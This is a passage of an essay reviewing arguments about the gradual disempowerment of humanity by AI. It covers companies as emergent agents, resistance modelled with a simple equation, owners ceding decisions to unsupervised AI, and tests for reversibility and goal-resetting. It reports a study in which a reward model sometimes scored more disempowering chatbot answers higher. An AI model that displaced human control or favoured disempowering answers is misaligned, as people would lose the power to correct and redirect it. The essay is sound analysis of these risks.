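Humanity could give up many operational decisions, as the company did, without losing control of its strategic goals. The number of decisions machines make is therefore poor evidence of gradual disempowerment, since it would be the same whether or not people could change what the machines were for.

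### Companies and states as artificial agents

In *Emergences*, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2019) thinks that companies and nation states are already artificial agents with goals of their own. People built them to serve human purposes, but he thinks they no longer do exactly what their founders, owners, employees or customers want. They have *emergent* goals, which nobody chose and which arise from the way their parts interact. For example, he says nobody at Facebook decided to encourage conspiracy-theory groups, but their spread followed from the company's business model.

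Hillis also describes a feedback loop. Large companies are good at gathering resources, and they invest these in computers and AI that help them gather more. He thinks people worry too much about hypothetical superintelligent machines when they could be working out how to control companies. In his view, AI serves mainly as the brain or nervous system of these larger agents.

Hillis uses Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that no individual controls such agents. In his version, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls, and no single person can match a large company. But a person would need to match the company only to control everything it does. A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without tracking every molecule of air, and a regulator can stop a factory from releasing mercury into a river without understanding its accounting. Hillis accepts that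 people have some influence over companies' goals. He worries that technology has increased companies' power more than people's power over them.

If companies and states are artificial agents, people have lived with them for centuries, and that record might be reassuring. The psychologist Alison Gopnik made this point after Hillis's talk. She dated these agents to industrialisation and said that people had since become healthier and better able to achieve their goals, on average. The physicist Seth Lloyd replied that life expectancy, nutrition and height in England declined between 1730 and 1850, as people moved from the countryside into factories and worked ninety hours a week. He seems to be wrong about life expectancy, because historians estimate from parish registers that it was higher in 1850 than in 1730. But average height did fall in the early nineteenth century, and people in industrial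 towns died young.

The long-run improvement was real, but much of it came after workers had organised and won shorter hours, safer factories and the vote. They could do this partly because the mills would stop without them. The history therefore supports the second step of the argument by Kulveit's group, that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. It is much weaker evidence about institutions that could manage without people.

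Because companies are made up of people, an employee who thinks a policy is senseless or unkind can sometimes ignore it. Hillis observes that this is becoming harder, because companies build their policies into software and staff can't make an exception even when they want to. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths added that pursuing an old objective more efficiently can be harmful in itself, because inefficiency had limited its worst effects. A lender that forecloses on late payers, for example, does less damage if its clerks lose some of the files.

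Hillis is still optimistic. He compares people in such organisations to cells in a body, which gave up reproducing independently but are generally better off than cells that live alone. The comparison is not very comforting, because a healthy body destroys huge numbers of its own cells every day once it no longer needs them.

### Would institutions adapt?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He says that in the account by Kulveit's group, and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to notice, argue, organise and fight back, so the process might stop, reverse or take different paths in different countries. People may even act before AI has harmed them. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring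 it down because customers rush to withdraw their money, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause social upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*.

Kulveit and colleagues expect opposition to weaken. People might use the state to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them could use their growing wealth to influence it too. The two sides disagree about whether people can win influence back faster than they lose it. A simple model, which neither side uses, makes this disagreement clearer.

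Let I be people's influence, from 0 for none to 1 for the level they have now. Each year AI removes a fraction a of the influence they have left, and people win some of it back:

I(next year) = I − aI + cI(1 − I)

The last term represents recovery. It contains 1 − I because people who have lost more have more to fight for, and I because they need influence to fight. The number c measures how effective their resistance is. If c is greater than a, influence settles at 1 − a/c. For example, if a is 0.05 and c is 0.2, it settles at 0.75, so people lose a quarter of their influence and keep the rest indefinitely. But if AI improves so quickly that a rises to 0.25, people always lose more influence than they win back, and their influence falls towards zero.

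Jedlička is right that a scenario without the last term omits something important. But including it doesn't show that people would succeed, because that depends on numbers nobody has measured. His point about expectations may matter more, because people who act early still have influence close to 1.

In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics who expect institutions to adapt often move the problem from one institution to another. If he says that automation will weaken people's economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute the money. If he says that the state will have less reason to listen to people, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will prevent that. Each reply relies on an institution under the same kind of pressure. The complaint is fair, but institutions can protect one another while each still has some strength.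 For example, a court can order a government to pay benefits, and voters can remove a government that defies the court.

Culture may be the least reliable safeguard. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of money or political rights, but may never notice that AI has changed their culture, because culture forms the preferences they would use to judge the change. If so, consumer boycotts and elections would help little, since both require people to feel that something is wrong.

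The danger of this argument is that a lack of complaints starts to look like evidence of harm. Researchers can sometimes check for an influence by comparing people who were exposed to it with people who weren't. When Piccardi's group reordered feeds on X, most participants noticed nothing, but the researchers could still measure the change in their feelings. But if AI changed an entire culture at once, researchers would have no unaffected group and would have to rely on older surveys, books and memories.

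### Would the owners still be in control?

Rob Wiblin raised another objection in a podcast interview with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Kulveit's group. If people own all the AI systems, they get the profits, so they should be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever.

Human ownership of AI is less reassuring if only a few people own it. Suppose a town has 100 workers who each earn $30,000 a year. AI replaces them all and doubles the town's total income from $3 million to $6 million, all of it profit for the AI's owners. If one resident owns 90 per cent of the AI and the other 99 share the rest equally, she receives $5.4 million and they get about $6,060 each, roughly a fifth of what they earned before.

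In that town, control has passed from most people to one person, which some critics consider the real danger. This is not what Bales calls the disenfranchisement of humanity. The other 99 people may not care about the difference, but it affects the remedy. If the problem is concentrated ownership, competition law, redistribution or public shareholdings could help, even if AI systems kept all the jobs.

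The economist Tyler Cowen, replying to Kulveit's group in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), expects neither outcome. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Cowen thinks ownership of AI will be widely spread because people can already copy good models cheaply. He adds that an individual has never had bargaining power against a society united against her, but societies hardly ever unite that way. He sees no reason to think AI systems would unite either, and expects them to check and balance one another.

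Mowshowitz answers that the scenario doesn't require AI systems to unite against anyone. Competition among employers protects a worker because they want her work. If an hour of it is worth £20 to several companies, they will bid her wage up towards £20. But if an AI system can do the same hour's work for £2, they have no reason to offer her more than £2, however fiercely they compete.

He also expects the owners to lose control. An owner who insists on approving each decision will be slower than a rival who lets her AI act alone, so competition will push owners to give their systems a goal and let them pursue it unsupervised. Sharma and colleagues say that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams do better while producing work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, more and more of the economy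 could be guided by values that nobody quite holds.

Owners can let someone else run a business without losing control of it, however. Shareholders have long left daily decisions to managers while keeping the right to replace them. An owner who can't check ten thousand trades a day may still have time to look at the results each month and change the goal. Mowshowitz's prediction comes true only if even these occasional checks become too great a competitive disadvantage, or if owners can no longer tell whether their systems are serving their interests. Both could happen, but the fact that AI makes faster decisions doesn't mean they will.

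### Telling disempowerment from delegation

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence on machines does not by itself meet this standard, and people could meet it while keeping all their formal authority. Formal authority may carry little real influence. Every act of Parliament still needs the British monarch's assent, for example, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

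Suppose a city assigns an AI system to run its buses, including routes, timetables and fares. Three things would help show whether the city had merely delegated the work.

The arrangement is *reversible* if people could take the work back in practice. The council may be entitled to cancel its contract at a month's notice, but this is little use if it has dismissed its planners and nobody else knows how to draw up a timetable.

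People can *reset the goal* if the council can tell the system to run a late bus to the hospital, even at a loss, and the bus then runs. It would not be enough for the system to work perfectly towards a goal set a decade ago.

The bus service still needs people if it depends on passengers' fares, drivers' work or local taxes. If an AI company paid the whole cost, residents who disliked the service would have to persuade the company to change it, and they would have little to bargain with.

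These features don't always go together. A patient under anaesthetic can't reverse an operation or change its purpose, but she has agreed to it and expects to wake up in charge of her life. Parents look after children whose work they don't need. The ability to reset goals seems closest to what people would lose in gradual disempowerment. Reversibility protects that ability if an arrangement goes wrong. Being needed is better understood as a cause of that ability, because it gives institutions a reason to let people keep it.

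The best recent measurements concern individuals. Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in chatbot conversations, and they describe the scenario of Kulveit's group as more permanent, structural and pervasive. For example, a woman could have accurate beliefs and act on her own values but still have no influence over her government. Their study suggests one way individual harm might grow. They tested a model that AI developers could use to score a chatbot's answers during training, and found that it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, even though it had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

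To detect a loss of control over institutions, researchers could track how long a city would take to get a service running without its software, or the share of public revenue that comes from wages. A fall in that share would be a warning rather than proof, since a state can get most of its revenue from other sources and still obey its voters. The evidence would be much stronger if a council had the legal right to change its system's purpose and ordered the change, but could not make it happen.
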